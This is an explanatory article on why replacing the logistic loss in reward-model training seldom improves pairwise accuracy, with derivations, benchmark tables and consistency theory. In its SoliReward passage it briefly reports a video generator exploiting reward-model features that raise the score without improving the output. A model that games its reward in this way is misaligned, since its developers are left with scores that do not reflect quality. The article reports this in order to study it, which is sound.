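# Why changing the training loss rarely makes reward models more accurate

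## How a reward model is trained and which losses have been tried

A reward model is a language model with a scoring head. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, with a higher number indicating a response that people are more likely to prefer. Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that became famous with ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores higher.

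The second step needs a loss, a function that measures how badly a model's outputs fit the training data. Training changes the model's weights a little at a time to reduce the loss. Nearly all reward models use the logistic loss. Researchers have proposed many replacements, usually with sensible arguments for them. In several controlled comparisons, the replacements left the reward model's accuracy about the same or lowered it, and it is not obvious why.

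### Preference pairs

The training data consist of preference pairs, each of which is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) prints a few real ones. In one, the prompt asks for a singer's home address; the chosen response refuses and the rejected response supplies an address. In another, someone wants help setting up an outdoor running routine. The chosen response asks what kind of running the person is interested in, and the rejected response asks what kind of program the person is looking for. Most readers would struggle to say which is better, but the label has the same form as in the first pair.

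For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, one of several sources of labels, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five people judge most pairs of responses. Each person rated one response "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. Annotators could not declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid. The team averaged the three closest judgments for each pair, dropped pairs where those three were far apart or averaged to zero, and kept 7,118 pairs. Each remaining pair has a winner and a preference strength of 1, 2 or 3.

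OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, had people rank four to nine responses to a prompt, yielding 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. Other labels come from a model instead of people. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) assembled about 80,000 pairs, nearly three quarters of them from a synthetic collection in which an existing reward model had scored five responses to each prompt. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one.

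### The scoring head and the uses of the score

A language model turns a text into a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). Its last layer, the unembedding layer, normally converts the latest vector into a probability for every possible next token. To build a reward model, developers replace that layer with a much smaller linear layer, which multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight and adds up the results to give a single number. They apply it to the vector at the last token of the response, the only one that can depend on the whole prompt and response. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe as discarding the outputs at all earlier positions.

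The new layer typically starts with random weights, while the layers beneath it come from the base model, the pretrained or instruction-tuned model the developers started with. Liu and colleagues, for example, started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B. A reward model therefore has most of its knowledge of language before training begins, and it has to learn from the preference pairs how to use that knowledge to score better responses higher.

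During training, the reward model scores the chosen and rejected responses separately, and the loss then compares the two scores. Once trained, the model can score a single response on its own.

The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-N sampling, in which developers generate several responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) trained the language model on the responses selected this way. It also used reinforcement learning with an algorithm called PPO, which trains the language model to maximise the score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Best-of-N sampling depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are.

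### From the Bradley–Terry model to the logistic loss

The logistic loss follows from an assumption about how people choose, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Suppose every item has a positive strength p. The Bradley–Terry model says that a judge prefers item i to item j with probability

p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)).

An item with three times the strength of its rival wins three comparisons in four. Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a neural network that can output any number, so the usual step is to write each strength as e^r, where r is the score. Call the score of the chosen response r⁺ and the score of the rejected response r⁻. The probability that a judge prefers the chosen response becomes

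e^(r⁺) / (e^(r⁺) + e^(r⁻)).

Dividing top and bottom by e^(r⁺) gives

1 / (1 + e^(−(r⁺ − r⁻))) = σ(d), where d = r⁺ − r⁻.

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and d is the score gap.

The rest is maximum likelihood. The best weights are those that make the observed labels most probable, which means making the product of σ(d) over all training pairs as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise. The loss for one pair is therefore

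−log σ(d), or equivalently log(1 + e^(−d)).

If the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected response scores 0.4, the gap is d = 0.8. The predicted probability that a person prefers the chosen response is σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the label were reversed, the gap would be −0.8, the predicted probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17.

The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 give the same results as scores of 1.2 and 0.4. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change the loss. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* set it by shifting all scores so that responses written by the human labelers averaged zero before reinforcement learning began.

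This objective has lasted. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) still calls the Bradley–Terry formulation the default for reward modelling from pairwise data.

### What accuracy counts

Researchers usually judge a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. A pair counts as correct if the gap d is above zero and as wrong if d is below zero, however large the gap is. Gaps of 0.01, 0.8 and 8 each count as one correct pair, although their logistic losses are 0.69, 0.37 and 0.0003.

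A model can therefore have a lower average loss than another and still be less accurate. Suppose one model gives a gap of 0.1 on each of ten test pairs. Its accuracy is 100% and its average loss is 0.64. A second model gives a gap of 5 on nine of the pairs and −0.5 on the tenth. Its accuracy is 90%, but its average loss is 0.10.

Developers do not train for accuracy directly, because the number of misordered pairs changes only when some gap crosses zero. A small change in the weights shifts every gap slightly but can leave that number the same, which gives the training procedure no direction to move in. Developers instead minimise a smooth or convex function of the gap, called a surrogate loss, expecting that lowering it will also put more pairs in the right order. The logistic loss is one of many surrogates.

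### The replacements

Liu and colleagues tried the first seven replacement losses listed here. The other three come from the Llama 2, HelpSteer2-Preference and *Secrets of RLHF* papers.

| Loss | Formula for one pair | Extra parameter | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (the standard) | −log σ(d) | none | maximum likelihood under Bradley–Terry |
| Hinge | max(0, m − d) | margin m | enforce a gap of at least m |
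| Focal | −(1 − σ(d))^γ · log σ(d) | exponent γ | concentrate on hard pairs |
| Focal with penalty | −(1 − 2·max(0, σ(d) − ½))^γ · log σ(d) | exponent γ | discount easy pairs only once the order is right |
| Margin squared error | (d − m)² | margin m | hold the gap at m |
| Pointwise cross-entropy | −log σ(r⁺) − log(1 − σ(r⁻)) | none | classify each response as good or bad |
| Tempered log | (1 − σ(d)^(1−t)) / (1 − t) | t, below zero | make the logarithm convex instead of concave |
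| Logistic with temperature | −log σ(d/T) | temperature T | tune how sharply probability responds to the gap |
| Logistic with a margin | −log σ(d − m) | margin m, set by preference strength | ask for wider gaps where one response is much better |
| Logistic scaled by strength | −s · log σ(d) | preference strength s | learn more from clear preferences |
| Label smoothing | −(1 − α) · log σ(d) − α · log(1 − σ(d)) | smoothing α | penalise overconfidence when labels may be wrong |

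*Skywork-Reward* misprints the formula for focal loss with penalty. It subtracts the chosen response's score from itself, which would make every gap zero and the loss a constant 0.69. The formula above subtracts the rejected response's score, as in the original source, *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024). The InternLM2 developers had 2.4 million pairs and worried that the model would overfit to the many easy ones. Their coefficient on the logistic loss stays at 1 while the model has a pair in the wrong order, and shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident of the right order. With their default of γ = 2, the pair with a gap of 0.8 keeps 38% of its logistic loss, compared with about 10% under the ordinary focal loss with the same γ.

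The name is also misleading. Liu and colleagues say the penalty discourages near-ties, but the original coefficient adds nothing to the loss of a close pair. The InternLM2 report uses "penalty" for a separate term that keeps all scores between −5 and 5, so that the reinforcement learning settings don't need retuning for each new reward model.

The temperature loss, which divides the score gap by T, changes the least of these losses. The model can cancel the division exactly by multiplying the weights of its linear scoring head by T. So for any model trained without a temperature, there is another that has the same loss with one and ranks every pair the same way. A temperature therefore cannot make a new ordering optimal, though it can still alter the path that training takes.

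Pointwise cross-entropy differs most from the standard loss. It is the only loss in the table that depends on the absolute scores and not only on the gap between them. InternLM2's complete objective also depends on absolute scores, but only through its separate penalty term. If the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the pointwise loss is 1.18. Adding 10 to both scores raises it to 10.4, although the order and the gap are unchanged. The loss pushes chosen responses above zero and rejected responses below zero for every prompt, even when the chosen response is only the better of two poor ones. The InstructGPT paper also uses the term "cross-entropy loss", but for the pairwise logistic loss.

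Hinge loss and margin squared error look alike but treat large gaps differently. With m = 1, the hinge loss is zero for any gap of 1 or more. The squared error is zero only at exactly 1, so a correctly ordered pair with a gap of 3 has the same loss of 4 as a misordered pair with a gap of −1, which is odd if the aim is to get the order right.

The tempered log limits the loss on a single pair to 1/(1 − t), which is one half when t = −1. The logistic loss has no upper limit and keeps growing as the model misorders a pair more badly. Label smoothing treats each label as if it had a probability α of being wrong, so the loss is lowest at a finite gap. With α = 0.1, that gap is about 2.2, where the predicted probability is 0.9. Without smoothing, the logistic loss keeps falling as the gap grows, though ever more slowly.

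Two of the losses use information that plain labels don't record, namely how much better the chosen response was. *Llama 2* had annotators grade this on four levels, and subtracted a larger margin from the score gap for more distinct pairs. Wang and colleagues tested that form with margins of 1, 2 and 3, and proposed moving the number outside the logarithm, so that it multiplies the loss. Suppose annotators called the chosen response "much better" in the pair with scores 1.2 and 0.4. The margin version gives a loss of 2.31, because the gap of 0.8 is well short of 3. The scaled version sets no target for the gap and gives 1.11, three times the ordinary loss, which amounts to showing the model the same pair three times.

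A margin need not come from annotators. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* takes it from the average gap that ten previously trained reward models give to the pair. (Its printed formula closes the sigmoid before the margin, which would leave the margin as a constant with no effect on training, so the Llama 2 form is presumably the one meant.)

The loss in *AdaJudge* (2026) combines a focal weight, a temperature and a weight based on the square root of the preference strength.

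### The puzzle

No formula has proved clearly better than the rest. Liu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 27B with the logistic loss and with seven of the replacements, and none of the seven beat the logistic loss on average. Meta's developers added a margin to the loss for Llama 2 but removed it for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the margin helped less once they had more data. Some teams, including Wang and colleagues, report gains, but Lambert finds that no single best practice has emerged from the many modifications.

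Liu and colleagues chose their seven replacement losses to widen the gap between chosen and rejected responses, but widening the gap on a pair that is already in the right order does not improve pairwise accuracy. This explains only part of the surprising result, because a loss that emphasizes difficult pairs should also turn some negative gaps positive, which would count toward accuracy. Liu and colleagues did not explain the result, and called the reasons "an interesting avenue for future research".

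## What the comparisons between losses found

These comparisons usually use RewardBench, a public test set for reward models. Wang and colleagues describe it as having 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, in four categories. Chat pairs a good response with a bad one, and Chat-Hard pairs a great response with a merely good one. Safety pairs refusals with compliant answers to unsafe requests, and Reasoning pairs correct and incorrect answers to maths and coding problems. The overall score is the average of the four category accuracies, so a model that guessed at random would score about 50%.

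### Eight losses on the same data

Liu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 27B on their roughly 80,000 pairs, going through the data twice (two epochs) in batches of 128. They published these RewardBench scores in October 2024:

| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Logistic with temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
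| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with penalty | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
| Margin squared error | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Pointwise cross-entropy | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

The logistic loss has the highest average but does not lead in any category. Tempered log did best on Chat, focal loss on Chat-Hard, pointwise cross-entropy on Safety and margin squared error on Reasoning. Each of the seven replacements beat the logistic loss in at least one category. Liu and colleagues write that the logistic loss "consistently outperforms" the alternatives, which overstates a lead of 0.1 points over the temperature loss and 0.2 over focal loss.

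The temperature loss and the logistic loss have the same optimal ordering of responses, yet the temperature run scored 1.5 points lower than the logistic run on Chat and 0.7 points higher on Safety. Differences of that size can apparently come from the path training happens to take.

A second run with the logistic loss supports the same conclusion. After the RewardBench maintainers told the team that about 5,000 of its training prompts might overlap with the benchmark, the team retrained the model on the remaining 77,000 pairs. The average score rose from 93.8 to 94.3, so removing 6% of the data changed it by as much as the difference between the scores for logistic loss and hinge loss.

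The paper's main text reports one score per loss, with no repeat runs from different random seeds. It lists one learning rate for the 27B model and doesn't describe any tuning for each loss. It also doesn't give the values of the margins, the focal exponent, the temperature or the tempering parameter, which matter a lot for some of these losses. Hinge loss with a margin of 10, for example, would still push a pair's scores further apart when the gap is already 9. The table is therefore good evidence about the effect of changing only the loss, but weaker evidence about the best each loss can do. A well-tuned hinge or focal loss might have scored slightly higher than the others.

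Tuning is a less convincing explanation for the result of pointwise cross-entropy, which finished 6.2 points behind. Chat accounts for 5.2 of those points. The model beat all the others on Safety, so it had not simply failed to learn. Another possible cause is the loss's dependence on the absolute scores.

### Adding preference strength

Meta introduced the margin that depends on preference strength in 2023, for Llama 2. The developers reported that it made their helpfulness reward model more accurate, mainly on pairs where one response was clearly better. A larger margin helped more on those pairs but made the model somewhat less accurate on close ones. The larger margin also pushed the scores towards two extremes, which the developers thought could cause problems in reinforcement learning. According to Liu and colleagues, that model was trained on about 1.5 million public pairs and 1.4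 million of Meta's own.

Meta dropped the margin from Llama 3 on the grounds that it helps less as the data grow. If that is right, the margin should have helped Wang and colleagues, who had only 6,766 training pairs. They trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on the pairs once, because a second pass led to overfitting. They compared the logistic loss with the margin version and with their own scaled version.

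They also had a quite different kind of reward model to compare. The annotators had rated the helpfulness of every response from 0 to 4 as well as comparing the responses in pairs. A regression model learns to predict those ratings by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and the rating. The team used this model as a competitor and also as a starting point for further training on the pairs. These are the RewardBench averages:

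| Loss | Starting from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Logistic with a margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Logistic scaled by strength | 92.7 | 93.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | – |

When training began from the instruction-tuned model, adding the margin did not change the average score. The model trained with the margin scored 4.1 points higher on Safety but 3.1 points lower on Reasoning. Scaling the loss by strength raised the average by 1.2 points, as gains on Chat-Hard and Safety outweighed a drop on Reasoning.

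The baseline for the right-hand column is the regression model's score of 93.0. Further training with the logistic loss lowered that score slightly, the margin version did not change it, and the scaled version raised it by 0.7 points. The team's best published score, 94.1, came from pushing the scaled model's weights further in the direction they had already moved, a step that does not involve the loss.

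Wang and colleagues use worked examples to explain why the margin version did poorly. Suppose annotators called one response "much better" than another (strength 3) and the model scores it higher by 1. The margin version gives this pair a loss of 2.13, the same as it gives a "slightly better" pair that the model has in the wrong order by 1. The scaled version gives 0.94 to the correctly ordered pair and 1.31 to the misordered one. This seems more sensible, since the model may not have made a mistake on the first pair.

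This may be due more to the size of the margins than to margins in general. With the largest margin, 3, the predicted probability has to reach 95% before the loss on a "much better" pair falls to 0.69, the value that the ordinary logistic loss gives to a tie. The search for good settings covered three learning rates for every loss, but no other margin sizes.

The equal search over learning rates makes this comparison fairer than the one by Liu and colleagues, but the team scored up to four saved versions of the model from each run on RewardBench and reported the best. This treats all the losses alike, but it raises every score and adds some luck to each. The team also retrained its scaled model without 42 of the roughly 10,000 prompts, because those 42 partly matched RewardBench prompts. The score fell from 93.7 to 93.3, a third of the 1.2-point advantage that scaling had shown over the logistic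 loss. Since that advantage comes from single runs, it suggests that scaling helps but doesn't establish it.

Wang and colleagues concluded that regression and pairwise training do about equally well, based on scores of 93.0 for regression and 92.7 for the scaled loss. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used the same two sets of annotations with many different base models and reports that regression won "by a large margin". The findings conflict less than they appear to because the later comparison used plain binary preferences, and in the earlier study the 70B model trained on those also scored 1.5 points below regression.

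Regression had more information to learn from, so that difference should not be attributed to the squared error. The pairwise data leave out pairs of responses that annotators could not tell apart, whereas regression can use the ratings of both. A rating also records roughly how good each response is, which a binary label does not.

### Comparisons with equal tuning

Both of these reward-model studies date from 2024. More recent work has tested many of the same losses in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In place of a reward model's score, DPO uses

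β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y after prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the model gave it before this training began, and β is a constant. The loss is the familiar −log σ(d), with d now the gap between these values.

Most replacements for the logistic loss therefore have a counterpart in DPO. IPO is margin squared error applied to the log-probability ratios, with a margin that depends on β. SimPO uses the logistic loss with a fixed margin, but it also averages the log-probabilities over the length of the response and drops the reference model. Researchers usually judge the text the trained model writes, not how accurately it orders pairs. A loss could improve one without the other, so the evidence from DPO is indirect.

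Wang and colleagues also tried their three losses in this form, giving each the same six combinations of learning rate and penalty for drifting from the starting model. They tested the resulting models on Arena Hard, which has 500 difficult prompts and uses a GPT-4 model to compare each answer with one from an older GPT-4. The logistic version scored 52.8, the margin version 52.6 and the scaled version 52.9, with 95% confidence intervals of nearly three points either way. Scaling by strength no longer gave a clear advantage. All three versions scored below the starting model's 55.7, although they beat it on two other benchmarks. Training the same starting model by reinforcement learning against the team's best reward model raised the Arena Hard score to 85.0.

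Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) made the most careful comparison of this kind in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They tested each of eight methods with at least six values of β and four learning rates, which gives at least 24 combinations per method. They did this for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on summarising Reddit posts, and for 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models on general instructions. They also checked whether the results held on a Mistral model and, for maths problems, on two sizes of Qwen.

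After tuning, all the methods did "similarly or worse than DPO", and many of the advantages that earlier papers had reported for particular methods disappeared. The remaining difference was that pairwise losses, which depend on the gap between the two responses' scores, did better than pointwise losses, which push the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down separately. It mattered much less whether a method used DPO's ratio to the reference model or the odds of generating the response.

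This result agrees with the collapse of pointwise cross-entropy in the Gemma experiment, even though the two studies used different models, data and measures, and only one of them tuned each loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the difference between pairwise and pointwise losses to prompt-specific biases. That is plausible, since a pairwise loss is unaffected by anything that raises the scores of both responses equally, while a pointwise loss may still penalize scores that are already in the right order. They found the difference mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty, with little on easier or harder ones.

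*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader comparison, done at Google, of 17 training algorithms. The team gave each algorithm the same budget and tried three values for each of three settings, making more than 3,500 runs on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. DPO and IPO were both in the leading group, so the logistic loss and the squared error again finished close together. The study could not have detected a small difference between them, because the judge was another Gemma model that the team rated as 70% accurate, and it compared answers to only 200 prompts. Their DPO also collected new preferences during training, unlike the usual version.

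### Where apparent gains come from

Developers who propose a new loss have more reason to tune it well than to tune the logistic loss, so the new loss can score higher even if its formula is no better. Conversely, a new loss can look worse than it is when someone trains it with settings that suit the old one, as may have happened in the Gemma experiment.

The settings matter enough for this to be a serious problem. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, 2026) ran DPO over a dense grid of settings at several model sizes. The results depended strongly on the learning rate and β, and the best values shifted with model size and training length. Choosing the settings with the lowest loss on held-out pairs didn't work well, because those settings were only weakly related to the ones that did best on benchmarks.

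Gorbatovski and colleagues added a β to two methods that originally had none, and tuning it improved both. A comparison of the original versions with a tuned DPO would therefore have partly reflected the fact that only DPO had a β to adjust.

By contrast, Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, left each method at its default settings. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with 20 versions of DPO, five times each, on pairs made from the model's own attempts at school maths problems. The model trained with ordinary DPO solved 49.8% of the test problems. Hinge loss scored 0.1 points higher, label smoothing 1.0 higher and IPO 2.6 higher, while a focal version scored 2.7 lower. After correction for the number of comparisons, the only statistically significant difference was for SimPO, which scored 11.5 points lower. Li concludes that the choice of loss makes a difference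 of about one point.

The data only weakly support that conclusion. The best version was 4.1 points ahead of DPO but still missed the threshold, because each version had only five runs and the scores varied a lot between them. Li says the design had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, but by a standard power calculation, that takes about 26 runs per loss, even without the correction. For 12 of the 20 versions, the final training loss was identical in all five runs. Li traces this to a bug that kept the random seed from changing the order of the data, which means the runs were hardly independent.

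Li fixed the bug and retrained a few of the methods three times each. IPO now scored 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, with standard deviations between runs of only 0.2 and 0.6 points. The 3.1-point gap is hard to explain by chance, and it is about three times the effect that Li attributes to the loss. But with a 7-billion-parameter model, IPO scored 2.5 points below DPO, and SimPO went from last place to first. The larger model was also trained by updating only a small set of added weights, although a check at 3 billion parameters suggested that this made little difference. A gain from a new loss on one small model is therefore poor evidence of a gain on a larger one.

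SimPO's last place shows how default settings can affect a ranking. Li set β to 0.1 and the margin to 0.5. *Pre-DPO* (2025), which took its search ranges from the original SimPO work, tried β values of 2.0 and 2.5. Because SimPO averages log-probabilities over the tokens, a β of 0.1 means that the two responses' averages must differ by 5 to reach the margin, so a typical token in the chosen response must be about 150 times as probable as one in the rejected response. With a β of 2.0, a ratio of about 1.3 is enough. Li argues that tuning would probably not change the overall conclusion, and the same settings did put SimPO first on the larger model. Even so, the 11.5-point deficit is weak evidence against the loss itself.

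Even a deliberate attempt to compare losses fairly can give one method more chances. The search in *Pre-DPO* began with seven settings for DPO and 12 for SimPO, because SimPO has a margin to tune as well as β. If all the settings were equally good and the runs differed only by luck, the best of 12 would beat the best of seven by about 0.28 standard deviations on average. With the spread of 2.3 points that Li reports for DPO, the extra attempts alone would give SimPO an advantage of about 0.6 points, which is more than the gap between the top five losses in the Gemma experiment.

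Research on metric learning had already found much the same thing. Metric learning trains networks to place similar images close together, and it also uses losses that compare pairs or triplets of examples. For several years, papers had claimed large gains from new losses, sometimes more than doubling the accuracy of decade-old methods. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) retrained the old and new losses with the same network and tuning procedure and found that the real improvements were marginal at best. Earlier researchers had often compared a new loss on a stronger network with an old loss on a weaker one, or had used the test set to decide when to stop training. Wang and colleagues used a similar stopping method when they chose saved models by their RewardBench scores, but they did so for every loss.

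Li points to a similar episode with generative adversarial networks, an earlier type of image generator. A large 2018 study found that most of the proposed variants did no better than the original under controlled conditions. Both episodes are good reasons to ask how a paper tuned its baseline before believing a gain of a point or two, though neither proves anything about reward models.

### Same labels or extra annotation

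The losses differ in what they require from annotators. Hinge, focal, tempered log, temperature, margin squared error, pointwise cross-entropy and label smoothing use only the annotator's choice of which response won. The margin in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* also requires nothing more from annotators, because it comes from other reward models. These losses can change how much each pair affects training, but they add no human judgment about the pair.

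The Llama 2 margin and the scaled loss need annotators to record how much better the chosen response is, and regression needs a rating for each response. The two margin losses that *When Distance Distracts* (2025) uses as baselines also need ratings, because they calculate the margin from the difference between the two responses' ratings. *AdaJudge* combines a focal weight with a weight for preference strength.

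In the reward-model experiments by Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, the only gains of more than a point over the logistic loss involved extra annotation. Extra annotation was not enough by itself, since the margin loss used the same preference strengths as the scaled loss but gained nothing from them when training started from the instruction-tuned model. Another experiment suggests that much of the gain came from the labels. Wang and colleagues again trained the regression model with the scaled loss, but on pairs derived from the old helpfulness ratings, and its score went from 93.0 to 92.9. The same loss had raised the score to 93.7 when annotators supplied the preferences by comparing responses directly. In nearly half of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, these direct comparisons produced a consistent winner, so the new labels contained distinctions that the ratings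 had missed.

Extra labels may also help when accuracy does not change. *SoliReward* (2025) compares two reward models for generated video, one trained with the ordinary logistic loss and one with a version that also allows ties. Their accuracy was comparable, but the video generator did better after training against the model that allowed ties. The ordinary loss had produced larger score gaps among the best videos, and the generator learned to exploit features that raised the score without improving the picture much.

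## Why most losses agree on the ordering when data are plentiful

Two reward models that order responses the same way have the same pairwise accuracy, however different their scores are. Classification theory implies that most losses should lead to the same ordering if the data include unlimited judgments of every pair and the model is flexible enough to give each pair whatever score gap makes the loss lowest.

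### One pair that people disagree about

Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B, and let d be A's score minus B's. When a label names A as the chosen response, the loss is φ(d), where φ stands for any loss that depends only on the gap. When a label names B, the gap changes sign and the loss is φ(−d). Over many labels the average is

0.7 · φ(d) + 0.3 · φ(−d).

With the logistic loss, this average is lowest when σ(d) = 0.7, so the best gap is d = log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. With the exponential loss, e^(−d), which comes from the older classification method AdaBoost, the best gap is half as large, about 0.42. With hinge loss and m = 1, the average is 1 − 0.4d for gaps between −1 and 1 and rises for gaps above 1, so the best gap is 1. With margin squared error and m = 1, the average is d² − 0.8d + 1, so the best gap is 0.4.

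The same calculation works for the other losses:

| Loss | Best gap when 70% prefer A |
|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.85 |
| Logistic with temperature T | 0.85 × T |
| Logistic with a fixed margin of 1 | 1.43 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.66 |
| Exponential | 0.42 |
| Hinge, m = 1 | 1 |
| Margin squared error, m = 1 | 0.4 |
| Focal, γ = 2 | 0.32 |
| Focal with penalty, γ = 2 | 0.83 |
| Tempered log, any t below 0 | grows without limit |
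| Pointwise cross-entropy | 1.69 |

The gaps differ greatly in size, but all are positive. Each of these models therefore ranks A above B and agrees with 70% of new labels, the most any reward model can achieve on this pair.

The size of the gap means something different under each loss. Applying σ to the logistic gap gives back the 70%. The squared-error gap is the difference between 70% and 30%. The hinge gap is 1 whether 51% or 99% of people prefer A. These differences could matter in reinforcement learning, but they don't affect accuracy.

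Losses that use preference strength can produce a different ordering, because they give some labels more weight than others. Suppose 60% of annotators call A slightly better (strength 1) and 40% call B much better (strength 3). The logistic loss scaled by strength gives A a total weight of 0.6 and B a total weight of 1.2, so the loss is lowest when A's reward minus B's is log(0.6/1.2) = −0.69. The model then scores B higher, although most annotators chose A. This may be sensible, but it lowers pairwise accuracy.

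### The condition on the loss

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats reward modelling as binary classification, where the task is to predict which of two responses people prefer. It can therefore use a theorem by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) about when a surrogate loss leads to the right classifications.

The central idea is classification calibration. A surrogate loss has this property if, for every pair on which people are not evenly split, the lowest average loss that a tie or a gap with the wrong sign can reach is higher than the lowest that any gap can reach. Minimising such a loss on one pair therefore gives the right order. Classification calibration does not guarantee accurate predicted probabilities. Hinge loss, for example, is classification-calibrated, but its best gap is 1 whatever the size of the majority that prefers A.

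A convex loss φ is classification-calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope. If a share q of people prefer A, the slope of the average loss when A and B score equally is (2q − 1) · φ′(0). When q is above one half, this slope is negative, so the average loss, which is also convex, can reach its minimum only where A scores higher than B. The slopes at zero are −½ for the logistic loss, −1 for exponential and hinge, and −2 for margin squared error with m = 1.

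Focal loss, focal loss with penalty and tempered log are not convex, but a simpler argument applies because all three fall as the gap grows. If a model orders the 70% pair wrongly, swapping the two scores gives 70% of the labels the smaller loss and 30% the larger loss, instead of the reverse. This lowers the average loss, so the best gap cannot have the wrong sign.

### Why shared scores make a difference

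A reward model gives each response one score, so the score gaps between responses aren't independent. With three responses, the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C.

The theorem that Tang and colleagues use applies to a model that takes both responses as input and predicts a preference. They conjecture that some of the results carry over to models that score each response separately, for example when the Bradley–Terry model is roughly right.

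Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 55% prefer B to C, and 64.7% prefer A to C, and the data contain equally many judgments of each pair. These preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, because gaps of 0.41 and 0.20 add up to 0.61, and σ(0.61) is 64.7% after rounding. Minimising the total loss over the three pairs gives these gaps:

| Loss | A minus B | B minus C |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.41 | 0.20 |
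| Exponential | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Margin squared error, m = 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Pointwise cross-entropy | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Hinge, m = 1 | 1 | 0 |

Hinge loss produces a tie between B and C. Each pair taken alone has a best hinge gap of 1, but if the gaps between A and B and between B and C were both 1, the gap between A and C would be 2. The total loss is lowest, at 2.506, when A scores 1 and B and C both score 0. Raising B to 0.2 would put all three in the right order, but the total loss would rise to 2.526. The tie falls on B and C because people are most evenly split on that pair.

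If ties are broken at random, the hinge model matches 58.2% of new labels and the other models match 59.9%. So the conjecture does not hold for hinge loss, even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right.

*On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (Gao and Zhou, 2012) proves this kind of result in general. It studies items that are either positive or negative, such as relevant and irrelevant search results. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. This problem involves the same kind of preferences as reward modeling. Suppose A, B and C have chances of 55%, 45% and 40% of being positive. When exactly one of A and B is positive, it is A 59.9% of the time. The corresponding figures are 55.1% for B over C and 64.7% for A over C, so all three are almost identical to those in the example. Such comparisons always follow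 the Bradley–Terry model, with each item's strength equal to its odds of being positive.

A loss is consistent with AUC if minimizing the average loss always maximizes AUC. Gao and Zhou show that classification calibration is necessary for this but not sufficient. Hinge loss is calibrated but inconsistent with AUC, because the lowest total loss is not the sum of the lowest losses on individual pairs.

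They also prove that a loss is consistent if it is convex, differentiable and never increasing, with a negative slope at zero. The logistic and exponential losses meet all four conditions. So does the squared hinge loss, because squaring removes the hinge's sharp corner. Margin squared error doesn't, because it increases once the gap exceeds m. It gets the order right in the three-response example, but this theorem doesn't guarantee that it always will.

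Hinge loss scored only half a point below logistic loss in Liu and colleagues' comparison, so its theoretical weakness seems to matter little in practice.

### Order consistency and classifiers

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the aim should be order consistency, which means putting any two responses in the same order as the true reward. This is enough for best-of-N sampling, because any increasing function of the true reward would select the same response. The Bradley–Terry model is also fitted to predict how often people prefer one response to the other, which is harder and unnecessary for this purpose.

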